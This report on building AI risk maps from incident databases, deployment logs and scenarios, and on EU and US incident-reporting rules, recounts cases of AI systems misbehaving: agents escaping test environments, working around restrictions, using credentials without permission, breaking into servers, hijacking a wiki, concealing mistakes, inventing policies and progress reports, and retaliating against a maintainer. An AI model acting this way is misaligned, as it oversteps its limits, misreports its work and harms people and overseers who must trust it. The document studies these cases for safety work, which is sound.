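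The reasoning model then acts as a grader. It checks whether a mistake by ChatGPT might have caused the change, explains any mistake it finds, and quotes the relevant passages. In one conversation, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake and repeated its answer each time the user questioned it. The grader concluded that ChatGPT had relied on outdated sources and should have told the user that its answer was uncertain.

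In the last step, models group the diagnoses by theme and summarise them. Staff can then read about a pattern, such as invented progress reports, instead of thousands of separate complaints. Each pattern is a possible entry on the risk map, and the conversations behind it can serve as test inputs. Staff can also use these conversations in a deployment simulation, in which the candidate model writes the next response in an old conversation.

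Conversations with a worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. This makes mood a useful but weak filter. In an invented example, 10,000 of 100,000 conversations show a worsening mood, and 2% of these contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. A reviewer who read all 10,000 would find 200 violations, compared with about 110 in a random sample of the same size, but would miss the 900 in the other conversations.

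Some harms are especially likely to remain among those 900 because the user has no reason to be unhappy. A person who gets good help with a fraud is presumably satisfied. The gift-card case came to light only because the user asked ChatGPT to rewrite pleas for money that were full of distress, and the program misclassified that distress as the user's own. Sheahan calls it "a fortunate catch". A user who enjoys flattery or believes a false answer would not set off the filter either, although the graders did find some problems that users seemed not to have noticed.

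The method also depends heavily on the grader. Sheahan had several models rate the severity of problems from 0 to 7 in real conversations and in human testers' attempts to provoke bad behaviour, then compared their ratings with those of human experts. GPT-5 was best both at judging severity and at finding real problems without raising false alarms, followed by OpenAI's earlier models o3 and o1. Longer reasoning also helped, but less than using a better model. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, was not capable enough for this kind of audit. An old log may therefore be worth searching again when a better grader becomes available.

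The test collection contained far more bad behaviour than ordinary traffic does, so false alarms would make up a larger share of what the same grader flags in real use.

Sheahan also checked whether the clusters matched what people already knew about OpenAI's models, and they did. For example, GPT-5 had more problems with tone than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements. This is reassuring about the graders, but finding known differences is easier than finding new failures. The spreadsheet macro is better evidence. ChatGPT's code deleted entire rows when the user may have wanted to clear only certain cells, and the mistake became apparent only when the user ran the code and wrote back.

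### What the 2026 disclosures revealed

In 2026 developers published parts of their internal records, which included many events the press had not covered. On 16 September OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Among other things, the models had concealed mistakes, used credentials without permission, put files on the public internet and exchanged messages between training runs that were supposed to be separate.

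OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* states that the company had observed the behaviour within the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, date the earliest event to October, about eleven months before publication. Both could be right if OpenAI discovered the event long after it happened.

Constantin (2026), in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, points out that all six cases involved unreleased research models or training runs, so they are not deployment records in the strict sense. They may be even more useful for OpenAI's next risk map, because a recent internal model is probably closer to the candidate than anything in a public database. One report also resembles a public incident. A model that could not find the earnings figures it needed made them up, much as Cursor's support bot made up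 a policy when it could not explain the logouts.

Ten days later, Mills (2026) gave a far larger number in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps. Many involved agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser.

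The figure comes from unnamed sources. It includes both tests and real use, and both successful and failed attempts, and most of the cases are not known to have hurt anyone. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of these events would be near misses at best, as this report uses the term.

The number is also less surprising given how much the companies test. Mills's sources put the number of test runs at hundreds of thousands or more. In one set of adversarial tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its closed test environment in 1.5% of runs, though it could not solve the tasks any other way. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 cases. The figure does show that the companies hold far more material than the AI Incident Database, whose numbering had not yet reached 1,700 incidents that month.

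On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases from the company's tests and its staff's use of Claude. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

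One of these cases shows how long a record can go unread. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On a page belonging to the Philadelphia police, it submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

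Much of that delay may have passed before anyone noticed the problem. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), a less established source, reports that Anthropic found the case in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the event and 11 days before the public report. The police also missed the tip, because the notification went to spam. If that account is right, Anthropic had a complete record all summer but could not have used it in a risk map, because nobody knew it was there.

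Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This prevents a repeat during testing, but later tests of the same behaviour must use imitation websites, and a model may behave differently on those than on real ones.

### Outsiders cannot check the records

If a developer bases its risk map on private records, outsiders have to trust its selection. They can look up Incident 1039 and dispute the developer's reading of it, but they cannot do the same with a summary of conversations that only the developer has seen. Even Sheahan's published examples are paraphrases, with direct quotations removed.

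Developers can reply that a risk map is primarily a tool for their own testers, who can read the original records. They have also begun to share some records with outsiders. Anthropic has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff, and has published the transcript from its experiment with Claude Mythos 5. Under OpenAI's new rules, any employee can flag a suspected case for review. Fried and Sabin report that the company intends to publish straightforward cases within six business days, cases that need a minor investigation within twelve, and cases that need a larger investigation later.

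These arrangements are voluntary, and the company still decides what to report. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had hijacked a wiki, but only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Even a willing company may have to leave out details. In October, Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

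A stronger arrangement would give investigators a right to the underlying material. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers, and the companies that deploy their models, keep certain information and give it to incident investigators on request. Useful material includes records of an agent's tool use and its written reasoning, since either may show why it acted as it did. With this access, an investigator could check the cause of an incident without the company having to publish its users' conversations.

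Outside researchers can study public conversations such as WildChat, a collection of chats that users volunteered. But people probably keep their more sensitive conversations out of it, and the way they use AI has changed since it was collected. OpenAI researchers warn that older public chats may not reveal the same failures, or the same rates of failure, as current private ones. To test this, they had five recent models write new replies in roughly 100,000 WildChat conversations and graded the replies for 19 kinds of problem. They then measured the results against the company's recent traffic, which is the only step an outsider could not have done.

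This inequality also affects companies that build products on someone else's model. A firm planning a support bot sees complaints from its own customers but not from other businesses that use the model, which may already have run into the same failure. The public record is therefore more useful to the firm than to the model's developer.

### Privacy, volume and other companies' users

Even the developer can't use every conversation, because of privacy. Sheahan's method leaves out users whose settings don't allow their conversations to be used, and these users may well differ from the rest. Someone who discusses an illness or a legal dispute with ChatGPT has more reason than most to opt out, so the logs could have the fewest conversations on the topics where a bad answer would do the most harm. A developer can partly make up for this with user reports and test conversations written by specialists,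 but it can't tell from the remaining logs how often the model gives bad answers on these topics.

Deployment records also contain far more material than people can read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to review. The usual solution is to have software do the first sorting. OpenAI's LASER method, for example, combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to choose the data most worth evaluating.

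Anthropic's security review shows that automated sorting can cover hundreds of millions of transcripts but can also miss incidents. The company first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, and the search missed a set of tests that had also been connected to the internet. Staff found this set in August while gathering files for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access narrowed these to 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

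Anthropic published that result on 9 September, nearly three weeks before it reportedly found the Philadelphia tip. Either the wider search did not cover that log or it did not flag the case, perhaps because Anthropic considers such behaviour much less severe than a break-in. A search for one kind of harm is weak evidence that other kinds are absent. Using Claude to review Claude's transcripts is another drawback, since a model may overlook the same things in a transcript that it gets wrong itself. People could roughly estimate how much the software misses by reading a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag.

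Finally, companies have different users. A developer whose customers mostly write software will have many records of deleted files and few of bad advice to distressed teenagers. If it then releases a general chatbot, testers who rely on those records will look for the wrong risks. The same problem arises when an existing product gains a new ability, because users of the old version could not have misused that ability.

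A developer can learn from other companies' disclosures what to look for in its own logs. Anthropic began its review of security tests because OpenAI had just revealed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Although the two companies' models and test environments differed, the review Anthropic published in July found three similar incidents in Anthropic's own logs, the earliest from April. A company about to release its first model has no logs to search, so it has to rely entirely on what others have made public.

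## The case for reasoning forward from capabilities and scenarios

Press reports and private logs cannot contain harms that no model has caused yet, so some researchers would start a risk map from what the candidate model can do. They take a dangerous capability, write a risk scenario (a step-by-step account of how the capability could lead to harm), and test the steps that the model could change.

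Large developers' safety policies often start from capabilities too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as Fortune (2025) describes it, covers potentially catastrophic dangers, such as models that help someone create a biological weapon, assist hackers, or improve themselves and escape human control. The framework can include a danger that no incident database has recorded. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires developers to assess certain risks, whether or not they have caused harm before.

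### Harms without a precedent

Some harms are too severe to wait for, however much an investigation would reveal afterward. A company can learn from its first few complaints that a support bot invents rules, but it cannot wait until someone starts an epidemic with a model's help before addressing that risk.

A new capability also changes what can go wrong. In early 2026, the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, were receiving a surge of poor code from people using AI tools. Then agents began submitting code on their own. When a maintainer rejected a change from an agent called MJ Rathbun, the agent wrote and published an article attacking the maintainer's character. The maintainer's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), calls this the first case of its kind. Someone who had studied earlier complaints about AI-written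 code would have tested agents for bad code, but probably not for retaliation.

This second argument weakens with time. The maintainer had noticed fully autonomous agents only in the weeks before the attack, so there could hardly have been a record of similar harms to consult. Anyone who builds an agent now can start from the matplotlib case.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares incident databases to past performance in financial markets, which may not indicate future performance. It lists identifying events without historical precedent as an unsolved problem and deliberately proposes no solution. The paper therefore supports the criticism of relying on incident records more than it supports scenarios as a remedy.

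### What an empty record proves

Suppose a developer searches *n* conversations and finds no case of a certain failure. If the failure occurs independently with probability *p* in each conversation, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of an empty record is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. The developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n.

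Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

After a million conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in a million. At that rate, the next model would fail about 3,000 times in a billion conversations.

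The calculation also works in the other direction. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a sample of one million is:

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

Suppose a model fails in a particular way once in 10 million conversations, and its developer tests about one million before release. The developer would have about a 90% chance of finding nothing, and would need around 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) reports that widely used models process billions of queries a day. At one billion conversations a day, users would meet this failure about 100 times daily.

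Aviation has the same difficulty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the American rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this from the record alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft, so manufacturers have to reason from the parts of the aircraft instead.

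An empty record is good evidence against common failures. A million conversations would contain about 100 cases of a failure that happens once in 10,000, and a competent search would almost certainly find some. But *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing any conclusion from zero events. If a grader catches only one case in ten, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 30/n, where n is the number of conversations searched. *Missing data as data* similarly argues that a city where 99% of people report having had no burglaries is probably safer than one where only 10% have reported either way.

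The number of relevant conversations may also be much smaller than the total. If the earlier model had access to a user's bank account in only 2,000 of the million conversations, the bound for that kind of use is 3/2,000, or about one in 670. If it never had such access, n is zero and the record gives no bound. This is the argument from new capabilities in mathematical form, and it also applies to biological weapons. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk, but that limit holds only for attackers with the tools of those years.

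Deliberate misuse also breaks the assumption of independence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phishing filter. An attacker who has failed 100 times uses those failures to design the 101st attempt, so 100 blocked emails are weaker evidence that the next one will be blocked than they would be if the attempts were independent.

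Developers can get more out of a small sample by measuring how close each response came to failure. Jones and colleagues estimated, for each query, the probability that it would produce a harmful response, even if the model usually refused. The chance of at least one harmful response to n queries is then:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

In a large deployment, most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities of producing harmful output. Researchers fitted a line to the ten highest values in a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries and extended it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, about half as often as predictions from a simpler method.

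This is useful, but the test queries have to resemble later use, and someone must first specify the behaviour. Even then, examples are hard to find. *PosteriorBench* (November 2026) is a benchmark that compares ways of generating realistic transcripts in which a model shows a chosen behaviour. No earlier training method beat simply sampling until genuine examples turn up and then training the model on them. For a failure that happens once in ten million conversations, collecting those first examples takes most of the effort.

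### From a capability to a harm

Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as building scenarios and estimating how likely and severe each one is. A good scenario names the source of danger, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the safeguards that could stop them, and the final harm. Without these steps, a test result is hard to interpret. A high score in a hacking test shows that a model could help an attacker, but not how many people would attack, whom they would target or whether the victims' defences would hold.

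An analyst can build the chain in either direction. An event tree starts with an event, such as the release of a model that writes convincing phishing emails, and the analyst asks at each step what happens if a safeguard works or fails. In a fault tree, the analyst starts with the harm and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Working backwards helps to find the smallest such combination, which is useful because preventing any one of its failures blocks that route to the harm.

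Murray and colleagues quantify the risk from the chain by multiplying how often somebody starts it, how likely it is to succeed, and how much harm it does. For deliberate attacks, they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. They first use historical rates and case studies to estimate these values for attempts made without AI, and then estimate how the model would change them.

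In the following example, which uses invented numbers, criminals send a deceptive email to an employee of a small firm, install ransomware that locks the firm's files, and demand money to unlock them.

| Factor | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 |
| An employee falls for the email | 5% | 10% |
| The program gets past the firm's defences | 20% | 25% |
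| The firm has no usable backup | 50% | 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **Successful attacks per year** | **50** | **300** |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$5 million** | **$30 million** |

The model would add $25 million a year. Doubling the attempts and doubling the success of the emails matter most, since each doubles the total. The developer should therefore first test whether the candidate can write persuasive emails to particular people, and whether it can do so in bulk with little supervision. Testing its knowledge of backups would waste effort, because the model does not affect that step.

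For a risk map, this order of testing is more reliable than the $30 million total. Four estimates differ between the columns, and if each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the total could be anywhere from about $2 million to $480 million. The lower figure is less than the damage without the model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such numbers can create a false sense of precision. Murray and colleagues address this by giving each factor a range and running a simulation that draws values from the ranges many times, which produces a range for the result. This helps only if the ranges reflect the real uncertainty and the simulation accounts for correlated errors. For example, an expert who overestimates the model's skill at writing emails will probably overestimate its skill at writing malicious programs too.

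### Where the estimates come from

Critics can fairly call such scenarios speculative, because nobody has observed the rates in the right-hand column. Murray and colleagues relied mainly on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for evidence about models because they found AI incident reports too scarce for robust statistics and not necessarily informative about new models. But they still have to ask experts to convert a benchmark score into the probability of a real event.

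The researchers show an expert a task from the benchmark and ask, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malicious program if this were the hardest coding task its model could reliably solve. The expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers, and revise them before the researchers combine the results. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to nine attack scenarios. Its simulations draw from each expert's estimates separately, so the final range also reflects disagreement between experts.

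This procedure makes the speculation easier to criticise, since a reader can dispute the 10% in the table without rejecting the whole scenario, but it does not make the estimates correct. As a check, Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that the expert was reading carefully, but it was only one person, and spotting a planted error is easier than estimating an unknown rate.

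Experts also have biases. Touzet and colleagues point out that people judge an event more likely if examples come to mind easily, so experts may give too much weight to a recent, highly publicised failure or a much-discussed theoretical danger. Those who write scenarios may then repeat the distortions of press coverage that they hoped to avoid. Larger and more varied panels help, unless all their members follow the same news.

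Choosing how finely to divide the chain is also a problem. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed chain leaves out other routes an attacker could take, which an expert judging the overall chance of success might have allowed for.

The method also depends on past cases more than its supporters' main argument suggests. In Murray and colleagues' example, combining the types of attacker, target and attack gives 560 possible scenarios, far too many to model. They narrow these down partly by choosing scenarios that have been common in the past, and add a few novel ones for variety.

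### What forecasters foresaw and what they missed

OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, which it opened to outside developers in June 2020, is a good test of scenarios because the company recorded both what it expected and what happened. OpenAI dates its research on misuse to 2018, when Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on forecasting and preventing such harms. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), also by Brundage and colleagues, explains that the company had set up its rules and detection systems for risks it anticipated from research. Its two examples of these risks are misleading political content written with GPT-3 and malicious software written with Codex, a model for programming.

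Concern about hacking turned out to be justified. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation that misused its models. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers used Claude to automate large parts of the operation. They targeted government agencies, technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and broke into a few of them. A developer that had waited for such a case to be recorded would have started testing years after OpenAI first worried about malicious code. The forecast was right about the type of harm, but a test of whether a model writes harmful programs on request could have missed the much greater capability needed to carry out most of a campaign.

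OpenAI's forecasts were less useful for everyday abuse. The company stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than political propaganda. Some used it to advertise dubious medical products and others to act out racist fantasies. OpenAI writes that it either had not anticipated such uses or had not expected them to be so common, and it had to change its detection systems in response. OpenAI's post gives no counts for each type of misuse, so readers cannot tell how badly the company misjudged them.

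A scenario can also lead to the wrong safeguard. OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because it expected misuse to resemble earlier influence operations, in which people wrote long misleading articles without language models. A pilot study found that the limits had little effect on policy violations. The company came to think that short posts that draw attention to misleading content might be the greater danger.

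Scenarios miss ordinary harms partly because the people who write them look for dangerous skills. Touzet and colleagues describe a distinction, drawn by Wisakanto and colleagues, between hazards that arise from a system's high capability and those that arise from its limitations. Cursor's support bot is an example of the second kind, and an analyst who began by asking what a criminal could do with the model would not have thought of it. Ziosi and colleagues similarly find that many companies' frameworks concentrate on capabilities and on tendencies such as undermining safeguards, and cover less systematically how and where people will use the model.

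Supporters can reply that scenarios need not be catastrophes. An analyst could start with a support bot that lacks an answer and work forward to a cancelled subscription. *The AI risk repository* (2024) describes an earlier taxonomy of language-model risks, by Weidinger and colleagues, that covers discrimination and misinformation as well as malicious use, and labels risks as "observed" or "anticipated". A risk map could use the same labels, so that testers know which entries rest on a case and which on an argument. Still, somebody has to think of the everyday scenario first, and OpenAI's list suggests that misuse experts do not reliably do so. Murray and colleagues also do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption.

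Near misses can make a scenario less speculative, because they often show that its early steps happen. Suppose experts estimate that an agent will use a login without permission in one task out of 1,000, and are about as confident as if they had seen it happen once in 1,000 tasks. The developer then finds 30 such cases in 10,000 logged tasks, none of which hurt anyone. Combining the two gives 31 cases in 11,000 tasks, or 0.28%, nearly three times the original estimate. Developers could make similar use of the agent intrusions disclosed in 2026, including the wiki hijacking covered by Collins (2026) in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. In the example above, the 30 cases are evidence about only one step, so the developer would still have to estimate how often an agent with someone else's login does serious damage before anyone stops it.

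## How laws and codes combine past incidents with other evidence

Rule-makers have mostly avoided choosing between public incidents, private records and scenarios. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has the most detailed rules, tells developers to use all three, but its instructions are stronger for some than for others.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but gives little detail on how. The Code, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies that detail. It is voluntary, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that companies that follow it comply with the Act. Other companies have to show compliance by different means. At the time, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic voiced support for the Code, and Meta said it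 would not sign. According to the European Commission, the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to a small number of companies, and the chapter's chairs drafted it for 5 to 15.

### How the EU code builds a list of risks

Under Measure 2.1 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has reproduced online, a developer lists the risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It has to consider what it knows about the model and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic.

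Appendix 1.4 adds four risks that every developer must assess, regardless of the record of past incidents: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Measure 2.2 then requires scenarios for every risk on the final list.

| Starting point | Where the chapter uses it | Force |
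|---|---|---|
| Public incident record | Measure 3.1, on information not tied to one model | One of eight suggested methods |
| Deployment records | Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release | Required, but the developer chooses the methods |
| Capabilities and scenarios | Appendix 1.4 and Measure 2.2 | Required, with four risks fixed in advance |

Developers have the least obligation to use the public record of past incidents. Measure 3.1 lists "historical incident data and incident databases" alongside literature reviews, expert interviews, forecasts and other methods. A developer may choose among these, so it could follow the measure without opening the AI Incident Database. Measure 9.1 also lists databases, along with police and media reports, but only as examples of places to look for serious incidents.

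Many precedents would not qualify for the list. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, affect the EU market significantly and be able to spread at scale. The login policy that Cursor's support bot invented would probably fail the first condition, since much weaker models also make up rules. The chapter lists hallucination as a possible source of systemic risk, so a developer might use Incident 1039 as evidence for a more serious scenario, such as false instructions to power grid operators. But a developer that did only what the chapter requires could leave support bots off its risk map.

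Under Measure 3.2, the information from Measure 3.1 has to inform the design of the evaluations, so a relevant case that a developer has found in a database should affect the tests. The company's own near misses affect them less directly, through the list of risks and the scenarios. Under Appendix 3, the tests also have to match the tools and software that people already combine with similar models, if the developer knows about them and cannot rule out the same use for the candidate. For example, a developer whose earlier model runs inside other companies' email programs would have to give the candidate a mailbox in the relevant tests.

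"Inform" is a weak verb, and the chapter doesn't require a separate test for each relevant incident. But the developer must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report explaining how it identified the risks, normally by the time of release. The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official who knows the public record could ask why the report omits a well-known failure.

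Incidents can also lead to a new assessment after release. Measure 1.3 requires a developer to review its whole safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has good reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, such as a serious incident or near miss in a similar model that suggests an unacceptable risk. Under Measure 7.6, an incident in a similar model can also undermine the developer's case that its own model is safe enough. The developer must then update its report and repeat the full assessment, starting with risk identification. An incident at one company can therefore require a competitor to reassess its own model, provided that the competitor learns of the incident.

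### Similar models and safe reference models

The glossary defines a similar model as one that the developer assumes to have "materially similar capabilities, propensities, and affordances", based on the public and private information available to the developer. Propensities are tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive. Affordances are what a model's setup allows it to do, such as through internet access. The definition does not address how well similarity predicts failures.

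OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Another developer can probably judge whether its own candidate model is as good at hacking as those agents and will have similar access to the internet. Judging whether the two models are equally inclined to work around a restriction would be harder, because that depends on tests and logs that OpenAI holds. The words "available to the Signatory" allow a developer that knows little about its competitors to find few similar models.

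Appendix 2 uses similarity for the opposite purpose, to excuse a model from some of the work. A developer may treat an earlier model as a "safe reference model" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The earlier model has been through the full assessment, or was on the market before the chapter's publication.
- The developer has enough insight into its design, behaviour and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for the developer's own models.
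- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The candidate then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if the developer foresees no materially different scenario, the candidate scores no higher on relevant capability benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless differences), and no known difference would materially increase the risk. Such a candidate does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report.

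The stricter test for reassurance makes sense, because a developer that wrongly treats a candidate as safe may release a dangerous model, while one that wrongly treats an incident as relevant only wastes some testing. Still, a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the chapter's assessment, partly because nobody has found a reason to worry about it. A clean record is poor evidence about rare failures. The benchmark condition reduces this risk, since a developer's new flagship will usually score higher than anything it released before and so won't qualify for the exemption. The exemption is more useful for smaller or cheaper versions of an existing model.

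A reference model can also lose its status because of a serious incident. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

### Reporting deadlines and who reads the reports

The AI Act requires developers of these models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), is narrower than the general meaning of "incident". It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Any one of these is enough (*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, 2024). DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined.

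Commitment 9 of the Code sets deadlines that define "without undue delay." Its list also includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorization.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
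| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The deadline for the initial report is counted from when the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved in the incident. This report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the developer's response. The developer can leave the root-cause analysis, which describes the inputs, the outputs and any safeguards that failed, for a later update, but must include it in the final report, due at most 60 days after the incident is resolved.

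Suppose a developer discovers on 20 March that its agent broke into another company's server on 1 March. The initial report is due on 25 March and the first update by 22 April. If the developer resolves the incident on 1 June, the full analysis may arrive as late as 31 July, more than four months after the discovery. Another developer would learn most from this analysis because it gives the cause.

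Near misses have no reporting deadline, and developers have to mention them only if they are part of a pattern that seems connected to a serious incident. Yet under Measure 2.1, developers are supposed to consider near misses in similar models. They can do this for their own models, but for other companies' models they depend on leaks and voluntary disclosures.

The reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, which must protect confidential business information under Article 78 of the Act. The chapter does not require a developer to publish its incident reports or send them to competitors. The developer must publish summaries of its safety frameworks and model assessments only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, a limit that CSET criticises. Outside evaluators get free access to the model and to any written reasoning it produces,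 but not to the developer's logs.

A confidential report therefore does not directly help anyone else draw up a risk map. If one developer reports that its agent escaped because a test environment contained a working password, a second developer with the same kind of environment learns nothing from the report. The second developer can make the same mistake and still have followed the chapter, because it considered all the information it had. The AI Office could prevent this by warning other developers without naming the first company. Measure 2.1 would then require the second developer to consider the warning, but the chapter does not require the Office to send one.

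The system also has two conflicting purposes, which are to help the industry learn and to hold companies to account. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds that few reporting systems do both, because people who expect a fine are less likely to volunteer what went wrong. American aviation partly separates the two. Its regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for pilots, air traffic controllers, technicians and other staff. In the EU, developers report to an office of the same Commission that can fine them. The chapter states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this may not reassure a company's lawyers.

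### American rules and the OECD's framework

The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the public record a clearer role. In the framework's MAP function, an organisation works out a system's context and possible effects. Under subcategory MAP 5.1, the organisation estimates how likely and how large each effect is, based on expected use, past uses of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports, feedback from outsiders or other data.

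NIST refers to "contexts" rather than "models", so a company planning a support bot would look at other support bots, whichever model they ran on, much as Trustible matches by intended use. The guide also covers ordinary harms, since it has no threshold for systemic risk. But the word "or" lets an organisation rely on other evidence instead, and nobody checks whether organisations follow the guide.

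California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It does not explicitly require them to consult past incidents. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably count only if the model had also deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

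New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but sets a shorter reporting deadline, and developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither law gives other developers access to individual reports. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, but from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary. The summary could alert a developer to a type of failure, but it would probably lack the details needed to write a test.

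The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, addresses the problem that countries and databases record incidents in incompatible ways. It proposes 29 criteria for describing an incident, covering the harm, the people affected, the economic sector and the AI system. If regulators adopted it, a developer could search Californian and European cases by the same fields. However, the framework does not require anyone to report incidents, and it does not make confidential records public.

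| Rules | Role of past harms in finding risks | Reporting deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Incidents and near misses in similar models | 2 to 15 days | Voluntary; the Commission can enforce the underlying Act since 2 August 2026 |
| NIST framework | Past uses in similar contexts and public incident reports | None | Voluntary guide from January 2023 |
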